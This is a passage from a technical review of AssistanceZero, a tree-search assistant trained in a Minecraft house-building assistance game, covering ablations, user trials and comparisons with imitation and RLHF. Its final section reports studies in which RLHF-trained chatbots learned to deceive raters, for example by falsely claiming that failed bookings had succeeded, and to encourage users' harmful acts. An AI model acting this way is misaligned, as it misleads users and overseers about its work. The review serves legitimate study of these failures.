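This is 0.8 when $p$ is 0.9, 0 when $p$ is 0.5, and −0.4 when $p$ is 0.3. The calculation changes slightly if the plan could also call for another material, because the wrong material in the right place earns 0. If a cell has a 50% chance of stone, a 30% chance of wood and a 20% chance of being empty, placing stone there earns $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$ on average.

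A negative expected reward doesn't necessarily rule out an action, because a wrong block does little harm if the person removes it at once. The search can account for this by simulating the person's response, or the value head can learn it from earlier games.

When a simulation reaches a new situation, it passes the result back along its path. Suppose it has taken two steps with estimated rewards of 0.6 and 0.2, and the value head estimates that the new situation is worth 3. The total from the start is

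$$0.6 + 0.95 \times 0.2 + 0.95^2 \times 3 \approx 3.50$$

The search includes this number in the average for the first assistant action and $0.2 + 0.95 \times 3 = 3.05$ in the average for the second.

After the last simulation, the probability of each action is proportional to $N^{1.5}$, where $N$ is the number of times the search tried it. If the search in the table had stopped after nine simulations, breaking a block would have a probability of 64%, placing one 30%, and doing nothing 6%. During training, the assistant acts on these probabilities and the policy head learns to match them.

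### Learning about the goal inside the search

The search treats each simulated human action as new evidence. If the simulated human places stone on the left wall, the network receives a history that includes this action, and the goal head updates its prediction for the rest of the wall. If the simulated human does something else, the predictions are different.

This lets the search determine when it is better to wait for more information. In the earlier game with goals A and B, a search that simulates both a left and a right step can find that watching one step before helping is better than helping immediately. The rule that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used can't detect this advantage.

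It is unclear how much AssistanceZero benefits from this in MBAG. The person has thousands of possible actions, so simulations with the same assistant action will often sample different human actions and reach different situations. A search with 100 simulations therefore probably looks only a few steps ahead, and the value head must estimate most of the benefit of learning something now and using it later.

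Treating human actions as evidence also affects how the search should estimate rewards. In MBAG, the reward is the sum of a part that depends on the human's action and a part that depends on the assistant's. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the two parts from different predictions:

$$\hat{R} = \sum_{\theta} R^H(s, a^H; \theta)\, p(\theta \mid h') + \sum_{\theta} R^R(s, a^R; \theta)\, p(\theta \mid h)$$

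The human's part uses the prediction after her action because the action gives evidence about the goal. Suppose a cell has a 30% chance of being stone and the simulated person puts stone there. She can see the blueprint, so the goal head might raise the probability to 95%, which makes her action worth 0.9. Under the prediction from before her action, it would be worth −0.4, as if she were guessing.

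The assistant can't see the goal, so its action gives no new information about it. The search can therefore estimate the assistant's part of the reward using the prediction from before the step, which makes the estimate less noisy. In the game with two goals, suppose the assistant helps toward A at the same moment as the person takes her first step. Using the prediction from after her step, the search would value this help at +0.45 in simulations where she goes left and −0.56 in simulations where she goes right. It would need many simulations to find that the average is 0. The prediction from before her step gives 0 immediately.

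The two estimates have the same average only if the network's predictions are consistent, meaning that its current goal prediction equals the average of its predictions after the person acts, weighted by the predicted probability of each action. Bayes' rule guarantees this, but a trained network satisfies it only approximately.

### Choosing the type of action first

MBAG has thousands of possible block placements but only six directions of movement, which can bias the search toward moving. Suppose the policy head gives a 2% probability to each of 30 placements and a 10% probability to each of four movements. The total probability is then 60% for placing a block and 40% for moving. But if all the actions look equally valuable, the formula selects each movement four times, using 16 simulations, before it selects any placement.

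Laidlaw and colleagues therefore split the choice into two stages. The search first compares types of action, adding up the probabilities and visits of all actions of each type, so placing a block starts with a probability of 60%. If it chooses to place or break a block, it applies the formula again to decide where, and with which material. As in AlphaZero, the search also adds random noise to the probabilities at the start, so that it occasionally tries actions to which the policy head gives a low probability.

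### How it differs from POMCP and MuZero

AssistanceZero resembles POMCP, an older tree search for problems with hidden information. POMCP starts each simulation by drawing one complete hidden state from its belief. In MBAG, it would draw a whole house and base every reward and human action in that simulation on it. Instead of drawing a house, AssistanceZero draws each human action from a prediction that averages over the possible goals, and it averages the reward cell by cell.

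Sampling whole houses would work badly with so many possibilities, because the assistant would need a set of complete houses that fit everything the person has done so far. Solinas, Haluška and colleagues (2026) explain in *Belief Embedding Tree Search* that the number of samples needed for an accurate belief grows rapidly with the number of possible hidden states, and that repeatedly discarding poor samples and copying good ones can leave only a few distinct samples.

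They also give an example of what separate probabilities leave out. Two cells each have a 50% chance of holding a hidden object. In one case, exactly one cell holds an object. In the other, either both cells do or neither does. The separate probabilities are the same in both cases, but an action that helps only when both cells hold objects is useless in the first case and worth trying in the second.

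MBAG mostly avoids this problem because its reward is a sum of points for individual cells. Suppose two cells are equally likely to be both stone or both empty. Placing stone in both has an expected reward of 0, which the search can calculate correctly from the separate probabilities. The connection between the cells matters once the person reacts to the first block, but by then the network can use that reaction to update its prediction for the second cell. The method would need changing for a game that gave a bonus for completing a wall in one material, because the search couldn't calculate the chance of the bonus from the separate probabilities.

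The problem affects the policy and value heads less, because they use the network's internal state instead of the 11,000 probabilities. *BetaZero* (2023), an earlier extension of AlphaZero-style search to hidden information, doesn't have this advantage, because its networks receive only the averages and standard deviations of a set of sampled states. On a medium-sized maze in a version of Pac-Man with hidden ghosts, it scored 41, while Solinas and colleagues' method, which learns a richer summary of the belief, scored 78. Solinas and colleagues attribute the difference to the information lost by using only averages and standard deviations.

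MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, works without being given the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes how it learns its own internal model of the environment, trained only to predict the reward, the value and the policy, so the internal state doesn't have to correspond to anything on the board. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that MuZero assumes that the agent can observe everything and that each action has a single certain outcome, and neither is true in an assistance game. Unlike MuZero, AssistanceZero keeps the parts of the simulator that are still valid, so its simulated futures are real arrangements of blocks. In those futures, only the person's actions and the rewards come from learned predictions.

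### Results with the cloned builder

Laidlaw and colleagues first gave AssistanceZero the same test as PPO, with the cloned human model as its partner.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best PPO assistant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

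AssistanceZero built over a quarter of the house and saved the human model 42 actions, and the pair also completed more of the house. It was the first assistant to be clearly useful in a game with so many possible goals.

The human model completed about 6% less of the house per action with the assistant than alone. Subtracting the assistant's share leaves about 53% of the house for the human model's 158 actions, compared with 71% for its 200 actions alone. The human model may have spent some actions removing the assistant's mistakes, or the assistant may have taken the easier parts of the house.

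The gain in completion also comes partly from the clone building slowly, since a faster partner would have placed some of the blocks the assistant placed.

The comparison with PPO also doesn't control for computation. AssistanceZero trained for about 8.2 million steps ($256 \times 64 \times 500$) and the best PPO assistant for 4.9 million. But AssistanceZero ran 100 simulations per step, or about 820 million in total, and each simulation needs a network evaluation when it reaches a new situation. PPO runs its network about once per step to choose an action. By this rough count, AssistanceZero used about 170 times as much computation to choose its training actions. In many applications this is a good trade, because computation is easier to get than practice with a realistic human model. But we can't tell from these results which algorithm learns more from the same computation.

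### Search as a teacher

AssistanceZero built 27.3% of the house when it used only the policy head during the test and 27.0% when it also used search, a difference well within the margin of error. Its advantage over PPO therefore comes from the way search improved the network during training, rather than from searching before each action in the test.

Laidlaw and colleagues estimate that an older graphics card can run about 20 simulations per action in real time, and they used this number in their tests. The instructions for the released code, *minecraft building assistance game*, start the assistant with one simulation per action.

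The test doesn't rule out that a much larger search would help. Twenty simulations are few in a game with thousands of actions, and the network had learned from searches five times that size. But studies of related algorithms suggest that the gain might be small. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested MuZero on eight tasks and removed the search from different stages. They scaled the scores so that an untrained policy gets 0% and the full algorithm 100%:

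| Where the agent uses the full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looks only one step ahead when learning) | 46.7% |
| To compute what the policy should learn | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both of these, but not during the test | 90.3% |
| Everywhere | 100% |

During training, search gave the policy better targets and produced better games to learn from. AssistanceZero uses it for both. In the MuZero experiments, search at test time helped much less than search during training, with exceptions such as Go. Raising the number of simulations to 625 even lowered the median score by almost five points, possibly because errors in the learned model accumulated.

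Hamrick and colleagues mostly studied tasks without hidden information, but Solinas and colleagues found a similar pattern in tasks with it. In their six tests, the policy network alone came within about 7% of the full search, and in two it did better. Their suggested explanation for one of these two results could also apply to MBAG. When almost every simulation leads to a new observation, the search stays shallow and compares actions using a few noisy value estimates. A network trained on many such searches averages out their noise, so it can be more reliable than any single search.

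### Which part made the difference?

AssistanceZero combines goal prediction, human-action prediction, search and a large amount of computation, so its success alone doesn't show that an assistant needs an explicit belief about the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested it with parts removed, and the results give some indication of whether that belief is needed.

Without a recurrent network to give it memory, the assistant could still predict goals and search, but its share of the house fell from 25.2% to −0.6%, which means it did slightly more harm than good. The 25.2% differs from the 27.0% above because it comes from a separate test, which probably used fewer games, since its margins of error are wider.

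Memory can record the order of the person's actions, her route, and how long she has left each of the assistant's blocks standing. A block she has walked past ten times without removing it is probably correct. Removing the memory also reduced the network from eight layers to six, so the smaller network may account for a little of the drop.

PPO used the same kind of recurrent network but did slightly better without the memory, so the difference must come from how the two algorithms train it. In AssistanceZero, training the goal and human-action heads also trains the memory directly, because remembering the right things makes their predictions more accurate. PPO has to learn what to remember from noisy rewards.

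Training PPO's network to predict the goal made the best PPO assistant worse, which suggests that the problem above was not PPO's only one. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) studied agents that had to track a hidden state. Training them to predict that state added almost nothing where recurrent PPO had already learned to track it, but it helped more where the learning algorithm was failing. PPO was clearly failing in MBAG, so that finding suggests goal prediction should have helped there.

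The more likely explanation is that nothing connected PPO's prediction to its choice of action. PPO would need hundreds of tries to measure the average value of placing the earlier block, which had a 55% chance of being right. Once AssistanceZero's goal head predicts 55%, the search calculates that value as $2 \times 0.55 - 1 = 0.1$ on the first try. The policy head then learns from targets that already account for uncertainty about the house. This depends on the prediction being accurate. If the goal head predicted 40% for the same block, the search would calculate $-0.2$ and treat placing it as a mistake.

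*Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) supports the distinction between having a belief and being able to use it. It tested one reinforcement learning algorithm with several encodings of the same belief on eight tasks, and found that even if one can accurately reconstruct the belief from an encoding, that encoding is not necessarily a good basis for choosing actions.

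The test without search supports the same conclusion. The policy head chooses an action directly from the history and doesn't have to use the goal head's prediction. A recurrent network can therefore help well in MBAG without a separate belief about the goal when it acts. End-to-end training was supposed to produce such a network, but PPO failed to find one. The search found one by using predicted goals to calculate its training targets. This suggests that the explicit belief matters mainly for training, and the finished assistant may not need it.

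This conclusion is still tentative, because the experiments leave one combination untested. The table shows the assistant's share of the house in each.

| | Without goal prediction | With goal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Tree search | Not tested | 27.0% |

The experiments lack an assistant that searches with a network that predicts the reward directly from the history, as MuZero's does, and that never learns from the blueprint. If this assistant worked as well as AssistanceZero, the search would account for most of AssistanceZero's success, but if it built almost nothing, the goal prediction would be essential.

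The closest existing experiment is *SkyNet* (Haile, 2026), which trained two versions of MuZero to play Skyjo, a card game in which most of the cards start face down. One version also learned to predict who would win and how the players would rank. It won 36% of its games against the ordinary version after 125 rounds of training, and 75% after 1,000 rounds. Extra predictions may therefore make a searching agent perform worse at first and better later. The same could be true of PPO's goal prediction, which Laidlaw and colleagues tested only in fairly short training runs.

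However, the predictions in Skyjo were about the outcome of the game, not the hidden cards. Haile also gave the more successful version an input that identifies the player whose prospects it is estimating, and that version became much weaker when this input was switched off after training. The improvement may come more from that input than from the predictions.

A second experiment would test whether the search is necessary by training PPO on the expected reward calculated from the goal head, such as 0.1 for the 55% block, instead of the +1 or −1 that the assistant happened to receive. This would remove much of the noise without simulations. If it worked, researchers could train assistants for large assistance games with a small fraction of AssistanceZero's computation.

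## Testing the assistant with real people

In every AssistanceZero result so far, a program played the human. For their trial with people, Laidlaw and colleagues used the assistant trained with their best piKL model. In simulation, the piKL builder placed or broke 245 blocks per house without this assistant and 179 with it, or 27% fewer.

A real person might save less than that, or nothing, if she gives different clues about her goal or works faster than the program did. She also reacts to being helped, for example by stopping to see what the assistant is about to do.

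### Designing a trial

In a trial, comparing people who build with the assistant to people who build alone shows whether it helps at all. Comparing it to an assistant trained by another method shows whether the training method matters. Comparing it to a skilled human helper, who can't see the blueprint either, shows how much help is possible.

People differ a lot in skill, and houses differ in size, so a trial that gave each group a different assistant would need many participants. Having each person build the same house under every condition requires fewer participants, but then practice affects the results. Suppose people need 5% fewer actions each time they repeat a house. If everyone built alone first and with the assistant three rounds later, they would use 14% fewer actions with the assistant even if it did nothing.

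A Latin square is a set of orders in which each condition appears once in every position, so each gets an equal share of early and late rounds. It doesn't stop one round from influencing the next. For example, someone who has just worked with an expert may judge the next assistant more harshly.

How helpful an assistant appears also depends on what is measured. Suppose a person working alone places 200 blocks, one every three seconds, and finishes in ten minutes. With an assistant, she places only 150 but spends three minutes watching it, so she saves 25% of her actions but takes half a minute longer. Participants' ratings can show frustration that neither number captures, but they don't always agree with performance. In one of the Overcooked trials, participants found one agent less frustrating than another that scored higher.

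### The house-building trial

Sixteen people took part in Laidlaw and colleagues' trial, and each got a $20 gift card. After reading a guide to the game and its controls, each participant received a different house from the test set, which none of the assistants had seen, and built it five times. They first built it alone for practice. They then built it once under each of four conditions, in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and with an experienced Minecraft player.

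The researchers drew four random orders of the conditions and used a Latin square design to expand them to 16, one per participant. If they rotated each order through its four starting points, as is usual, each condition appeared in each position for four participants. Participants didn't know which assistant they had or whether the three assistants differed.

After each round, participants answered questions about their own performance and the assistant's, including whether it had understood their intentions. They rated its overall helpfulness from 1 to 5:

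| Assistant | Average helpfulness | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Expert human | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

AssistanceZero was clearly better than SFT, which participants described as no help at all. Its rating was close to the middle of the scale, about 60% of the way from SFT's to the expert's. The description of the remaining gap as sizeable in the paper's main text fits these numbers better than the claim in a caption that participants rated AssistanceZero nearly as helpful as the expert.

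The objective measure was the number of blocks a participant placed or broke, divided by the number they needed alone. Someone who needs 200 actions alone and 150 with an assistant scores 0.75. With AssistanceZero, participants needed significantly fewer actions than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided). The paper charts the average reduction but doesn't give a number, so it is hard to compare with the 27% reduction in simulation.

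### What the assistant did

The simplest of the three kinds of help shown on the project page is digging out a foundation that the person has outlined. Finishing a roof is harder, because the assistant has to work out the roof's pattern from the part already built. In the roof video, the person starts the roof and then works on another part of the house while the assistant continues. They divided the work this way even though the assistant had trained with a builder that planned as if nobody would help.

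The third kind is learning from corrections, as in the earlier example of the walls that were one block too high. This particularly impressed participants. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, they noticed that after they broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant would break several more.

Suppose the assistant adds an unwanted row of 12 blocks. Removing it alone would take the person 12 actions, but if she breaks two blocks and the assistant breaks the other ten, she needs only two. She would still have been better off without the row. But MBAG's reward encourages the assistant to guess, and people will more easily put up with wrong guesses that they can correct quickly.

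The trial doesn't show how reliable this behavior is. The researchers chose the three examples, and the project page has complete recordings of only two of the 16 participants. The paper doesn't report how often the assistant generalized from a correction, or how often it did so wrongly. A person may break a single block because she wants a window there, and an assistant that then removed the whole row would make more work for her. A proper test would include corrections that apply to the whole row and corrections that apply to only one block, and check whether the assistant can tell them apart.

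### How much sixteen people can show

A one-sided test checks only whether people used fewer actions, not whether they used more, so it is easier to pass than the more common two-sided test. If the saving varied between participants with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, an average saving of 13% across 16 people would pass the one-sided test, while the two-sided test would require 16%. A two-sided test would have been the better choice because an assistant that builds in the wrong places can easily make extra work. Laidlaw and colleagues don't give the exact p-value, so it is unclear whether their result would have passed one.

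The measure also relies heavily on the round that each participant built alone. If a participant was clumsy in that round, all three assistants look good in their results, because that round provides the denominator for all three scores. Averaging over 16 people reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

Having participants build the same house every round makes the comparison fairer but the situation less natural. By the first measured round, they had already built the house once, so they probably hesitated and backtracked less than someone building it for the first time. This could have made their goals easier to infer or left the assistant less to do. Each person also spent only one round with each assistant. People who used an assistant for weeks might learn to use it better or get tired of correcting it.

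Sixteen people are enough to detect a large, consistent benefit, but too few to show who benefits most. If a quarter of them had been beginners, for example, any conclusion about beginners would have been based on four people and four houses.

### What a misread goal costs

An earlier trial gives a better idea of how gains shrink when people replace simulated partners. Woodward and colleagues asked ten people unfamiliar with the research to play their fruit-collecting game in place of the artificial partner. Each person played 20 games with one of ten separately trained assistants and 20 without, and the order of the two sets was random.

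| Players | Average score | Earned by assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial partner alone | 3.9 | – |
| Artificial partner and assistant | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Person alone | 3.8 | – |
| Person and assistant | 4.2 | 1.3 |

The assistant added 0.7 points when working with its simulated training partner and 0.4 when working with people. The improvement for people was statistically significant (confidence above 99%), but it was over a third smaller than the improvement in simulation.

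The loss came from the 12% of games with people in which the assistant misread the goal and collected only the wrong fruit. In the remaining games, the pair averaged 4.7 points, about the same as with the artificial partner. Woodward and colleagues conclude that the assistant coordinated just as well with people but sometimes misunderstood them, because it had adapted to the way its training partner revealed the goal.

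From these averages we can estimate the score $x$ in the games that went wrong:

$$0.88 \times 4.7 + 0.12 \times x = 4.2$$

This gives about 0.5 points, though the estimate is rough because the published averages are rounded. By this estimate, people scored about 0.9 points more than they did alone when the assistant's inference was correct, and about 3.3 points less when it was wrong. If the assistant had been wrong in about one game in five, people would have done just as well without it.

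The game is unusually harsh in this respect because it lasts only ten steps and nobody can put a fruit back. In Minecraft, a builder can remove a wrong block and show the assistant its mistake. On the other hand, this assistant had to distinguish only two goals.

### Four household tasks

In the *MindZero* trial, twelve university students did four tasks in O-WAH's simulated home, in sessions of about an hour. The researchers compared working alone with three versions of the helper, which differed only in the language model that guessed the goal: a small model before training, the same model after training, and Gemini-3-Flash, a much larger commercial model. The table gives the speedup on each task.

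| Task | Steps alone | Untrained model | Trained model | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 23.7% | 37.5% | 38.4% |
| Second | 47 | −18.5% | 7.6% | 21.6% |
| Third | 47 | 9.2% | 15.5% | 7.6% |
| Fourth | 114 | −3.9% | 18.3% | 26.1% |
| Average | – | 2.6% | 19.7% | 23.4% |

The trained model helped on every task, and its average was close to the 19.1% it had achieved with a simulated person. The untrained model slowed people down on two of the four tasks, so people can be better off alone on some tasks even when the average is positive.

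The paper calls the trained model's performance comparable to Gemini-3-Flash's because the difference was not significant (p = 0.24). But this p-value matches a one-sided test on the four task averages, which treats the trial as having four observations instead of 12 participants. The same averages give a 95% confidence interval of −11 to +19 percentage points for Gemini's lead, so the trial can't show that the two models are equally good. The evidence that training helped is stronger. The trained model beat the untrained one on all four tasks, by 17 points on average, and a two-sided test on those differences gives p ≈ 0.03.

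*MindZero* doesn't report the order in which people went through the conditions, or how many people did each task with each helper. If everyone did each task once, there were 48 games, or three for each combination of task and condition. One unusually slow person could then change an average considerably.

### The three trials compared

| | House building | Fruit collecting | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
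| Possible goals | About $10^{400}$ | 2 | Hundreds |
| Participants | 16 | 10 | 12 |
| Each person's part | One house, five times | 40 short games | Four tasks |
| Compared with | Alone, SFT assistant, expert human | Alone | Alone, untrained model, Gemini-3-Flash |
| Main measure | Own actions relative to building alone | Shared score | Speedup in steps |
| Ratings | Yes | None reported | None reported |
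| Result | Fewer actions; helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 | 4.2 points, compared with 3.8 alone | 19.7% speedup |

The results are hard to compare directly. A 19.7% speedup means that the task took about 16% fewer steps, but the person may have been acting in all of them. If she took 16% fewer actions herself, the task could still take just as long.

The house-building trial is the most informative of the three. It has by far the most goals, includes a human expert, and recorded what people thought of the help. It is also the only one in which the assistant was trained with reinforcement learning to help with so many hidden goals. In the household trial, reinforcement learning trained the model that predicts the goal, and a separate planner chose the helper's actions.

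### Partners who behave unusually

Small trials usually miss rare events. A situation that comes up in 1% of games has only a 15% chance of appearing even once in 16 games. If 100,000 people each play one game, it comes up about 1,000 times.

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, first tried to measure robustness in Overcooked by having agents play with people, but found that people's behavior varied too much to give a clear result without a huge sample. They turned instead to unit testing, a software engineering method in which programmers check a program on chosen inputs with known right answers.

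They looked for situations in which any sensible cook would know what to do, and wrote three types of test:

- Some change the kitchen. A finished soup may be sitting on a counter, for example, and the agent passes if it picks the soup up and delivers it.
- Others change the partner in a way that is visible immediately. A partner may be carrying a soup toward the serving area with the agent in the way, and the agent has to move.
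- The rest require the agent to notice something over time. If the partner stands still or acts at random, the agent has to take over the partner's tasks.

Each test has several versions with slightly different starting positions, because a trained network may pass one and fail another for no obvious reason. An agent's score is the share of attempts it passes. None of the agents trained with PPO scored above 65%. A hand-written planning program scored 86%, 95% and 75% on the three types of test, so the tests were not unreasonably hard. The 75% was on the memory tests, which is surprising because the program has almost no memory. An agent can evidently pass many of these tests without remembering much, so a good score doesn't prove that it has recognized what kind of partner it is working with.

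The tests sometimes contradicted the usual measure, average reward with a set of held-out partners. When Knott and colleagues started training games from situations recorded in games between people, agents passed more tests, but their average reward stayed the same or fell, depending on the partners they had trained with. Agents trained with a mixture of cloned and planning partners earned a higher average reward than agents trained with clones alone, but their test scores were about the same. The held-out partners were also a mixture of clones and planners, so the reward probably rose because the agents had trained with similar partners. The same caution applies to the test of MBAG assistants with eight human models, because none of those models was designed to behave unusually.

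Later work has used similar tests to find specific weaknesses, as *PopGen* did with its partner that only served soup.

Assistance games need a different kind of test because the right action usually depends on a goal that the assistant doesn't know. Knott and colleagues left out situations where the right action was unclear, but suggested that future tests could accept any of several reasonable responses. In MBAG, a test might have the person outline a foundation and then stand still for two minutes. The assistant would pass if it kept digging inside the outline or waited, and fail if it guessed at the rest of the building and filled the site with blocks. Other tests could have a person build the roof before the walls, or change her mind and take down a correct wall.

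### Signs that the help is failing

Averages can look good even when the person is working around the assistant, for example by waiting to see what it will do. A person who waits places fewer blocks, so Laidlaw and colleagues' measure counts her waiting as saved effort. Recording the total time and her idle time would distinguish waiting from real savings in effort. Some waiting is harmless, for instance when the assistant is finishing the last wall and she has nothing left to do.

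Another sign is that she undoes the assistant's work. A house might take her 200 actions alone. If the assistant places 60 correct blocks and 20 wrong ones that she has to break, she still needs 160 actions. That is 20% fewer, but an eighth of them are repairs. MBAG already tracks who last changed each cell, so a researcher could count these repairs separately. The repair count may explain a low rating better than the total number of actions does.

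The hardest sign to spot is a person changing how she works so that the assistant will understand her or stay out of her way. People did this in Overcooked when they gave way to the self-play agents. When a person adapts like this, the score recovers even though the assistant hasn't adapted.

Having each participant build the same house several times is useful because the round she builds alone shows how she normally works. If she leaves the roof to the assistant and starts on the windows, she has changed her order of work but has less to do. If she keeps interrupting a wall to place sample blocks elsewhere and check whether the assistant follows them, she is spending effort on teaching it. That may be worthwhile if the assistant then builds a whole wall correctly, but if she has to do it again for every wall, she might be quicker alone.

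## Comparing the result with assistants trained by imitation and human feedback

Participants in the house-building trial said the SFT assistant was no help at all. Laidlaw and colleagues included it to find out whether an assistance game trains better assistants than imitation does, since chatbots and coding tools first learn by imitation.

Laidlaw and colleagues built two baselines that follow the early stages of training a language model. A language model first learns to predict text that people have written. For the equivalent in MBAG, they recorded the cloned builder playing 10,000 games, apparently alone, with houses from the training set. They removed the blueprints from the recordings and trained a recurrent network to predict the builder's next action. Used as an assistant, this pretrained network resembles GitHub Copilot, which suggests the code a programmer is likely to write next.

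The researchers made the SFT assistant by further training the same network to imitate the experienced player who had helped in nine of the 18 recorded games. They tried 540 combinations of settings with the cloned builder, retested the best 20 for 1,000 games each, and kept the one that built the most. Its poor results are therefore probably not due to a lack of tuning.

The table shows how each assistant did with the piKL builder, the human model that combines a clone with search.

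| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| SFT | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The imitation baselines saved the builder four or five actions, which is about the margin of error (±4). AssistanceZero saved 66 (±11), and the difference is far too large to be chance.

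The builder completed about 0.37% of the house per action both with AssistanceZero and alone, so repairing the assistant's mistakes can't have taken much of its effort.

### Predicting an action and complementing it

Suppose a person is laying a row of 12 blocks from left to right, one per step. An assistant that predicts her perfectly puts the same block in the same cell at the same moment, which saves her nothing. If it instead starts at the right-hand end, it saves her six blocks, though its actions would be poor predictions of hers. Prediction works better in a code editor, where the programmer can stop typing and accept the suggestion, than in MBAG, where both players act at once.

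The pretrained network also learned to copy the builder's walking and pausing, which make up most of the builder's steps. Laidlaw and colleagues then made the assistant favor its most likely actions by raising each probability to the power of 1/0.3 and rescaling them to sum to 1. If the network gives a 40% probability to doing nothing and 20% to each of three placements, the builder will probably place a block, but the adjusted assistant does nothing 77% of the time. The adjustment is meant to keep the assistant from acting when it is unsure, but it also makes the assistant less likely to act when several useful actions are about equally likely.

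The SFT assistant had a better example to follow, an expert who also couldn't see the blueprint and was trying to help rather than build alone. Participants in the trial rated an expert helper above AssistanceZero, so an assistant that imitated such an expert perfectly would probably have beaten AssistanceZero. The SFT assistant probably fell short because nine games are too few to learn from. The result is therefore evidence against learning to assist from a handful of demonstrations, but much weaker evidence against imitation with plenty of them.

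### The missing RLHF assistant

Laidlaw and colleagues did not train an assistant with RLHF, so their experiments can't show that AssistanceZero is better than RLHF. They give several reasons for leaving it out.

One reason is that RLHF usually treats the task as having a single agent, while MBAG has a second player. This is a weak reason, because the paper's PPO assistants already trained with a fixed human model as part of the environment.

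They also point out that raters of chatbots compare conversations that differ only in the last message. The equivalent in MBAG would be to compare single actions, but more than half of these are movements, and it is hard to say whether moving left is more helpful than moving up. Raters could instead compare longer stretches of play. A simulator can copy a half-built house, let two assistants continue from it for a minute each, and show a rater both results. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does something similar for robots, learning a reward from people's preferences between whole trajectories and their stated reasons for those preferences.

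Finally, Laidlaw and colleagues note that SFT alone can make a language model perform nearly as well as RLHF does. Those models have already learned a lot in pretraining. The pretrained network in MBAG built 2.3% of the house, so there is little reason to expect SFT alone to come close to RLHF there.

The weakness of the SFT assistant might have been a better reason to leave out RLHF. RLHF normally starts from an assistant that has become fairly competent through imitation, and raters can't reward good building if they hardly ever see any. PPO, which RLHF often uses, also built very little in MBAG, even though it trained on the true score. It would probably do no better with a reward estimated from ratings. But researchers could use a different algorithm, so PPO's poor result doesn't rule out RLHF in MBAG.

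### Feedback in a simulated house

The closest real example comes from DeepMind. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to follow spoken-style requests and answer questions in a simulated house called the Playhouse. They started with an agent from *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) that imitated people. Learning from rewards had been left for later in that paper.

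Abramson and colleagues avoided the problem of judging single movements. Raters watched recordings and marked only the moments when the agent made clear progress or a clear mistake, such as picking up the right object or dropping it. From these marks, a network learned to give each moment $t$ a score $U_t$ for how well the task was going. It models the probability that a rater prefers a later moment $t'$ to an earlier moment $t$ as

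$$P(t' \text{ better than } t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U_{t'} - U_t)}}$$

If the score rises by 2, for example, the probability is 88%. The agent's reward at each step is the change in score, $U_{t+1} - U_t$. MBAG's reward has the same form, but a program calculates the progress from the blueprint instead of estimating it from people's judgments.

When people gave the trained agent requests in live sessions, they judged 89% of the interactions successful, which was 93% of the success rate for people in the same role. The agent did significantly better than one trained by imitation alone. On an automatic test of placing one object next to another, human feedback roughly doubled the agent's success rate. The agent also did better than an imitation agent more than twice its size.

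Abramson and colleagues also trained agents on programmed rewards for six simple tasks. These agents did well on the tasks but poorly on people's own requests. An exact reward is of limited use if the training tasks don't resemble what people ask for, and an assistant trained in an assistance game could have the same problem.

The Playhouse agent had an easier problem than the MBAG assistant in one respect, because people told it what they wanted. It also required 5.1 million feedback marks on 364,690 five-minute episodes, or about 30,000 hours of recordings. A university lab could not easily collect that much feedback, but in MBAG a program with access to the blueprint could provide simulated ratings.

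More recent work with robots has been smaller. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found 20 studies from 2020 to 2025 in which robots, including navigating machines and assistive arms, learned from real people's feedback and the researchers measured effects on both the robots and the people. Many of the studies were pilots with fewer than 25 participants. In the team's own virtual reality experiment, voluntary feedback reflected how safe people felt better than feedback the system asked for. This suggests that letting raters choose which moments to mark, as in the Playhouse, may also give better information.

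These projects show that RLHF can train agents that move and act alongside people. None of them tested it in a game where the agent must infer the goal from a very large set of possible goals.

### Deceiving the rater

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF can reward an assistant for fooling its raters, while an assistance game does not, because the score depends on the person's actual goal. Their experiments don't test this claim, since MBAG has no rater and both players can see every block, so an assistant can't make a bad wall look like a good one. The evidence for it comes from research on language models.

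In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved that when raters see only part of what happens, RLHF can favor an assistant that makes results look better than they are, or one that wastes effort making a good impression.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a chatbot is trained on its users' ratings. A language model wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations in 28 settings, which included therapy-like conversations, bookings, risky decisions and politics. Another language model played the user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as a thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these examples, had it hold new conversations, and repeated the process.

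The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of the settings, but within a few rounds it was behaving harmfully. In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this. They gave low ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In the therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted to drink, steal or become violent.

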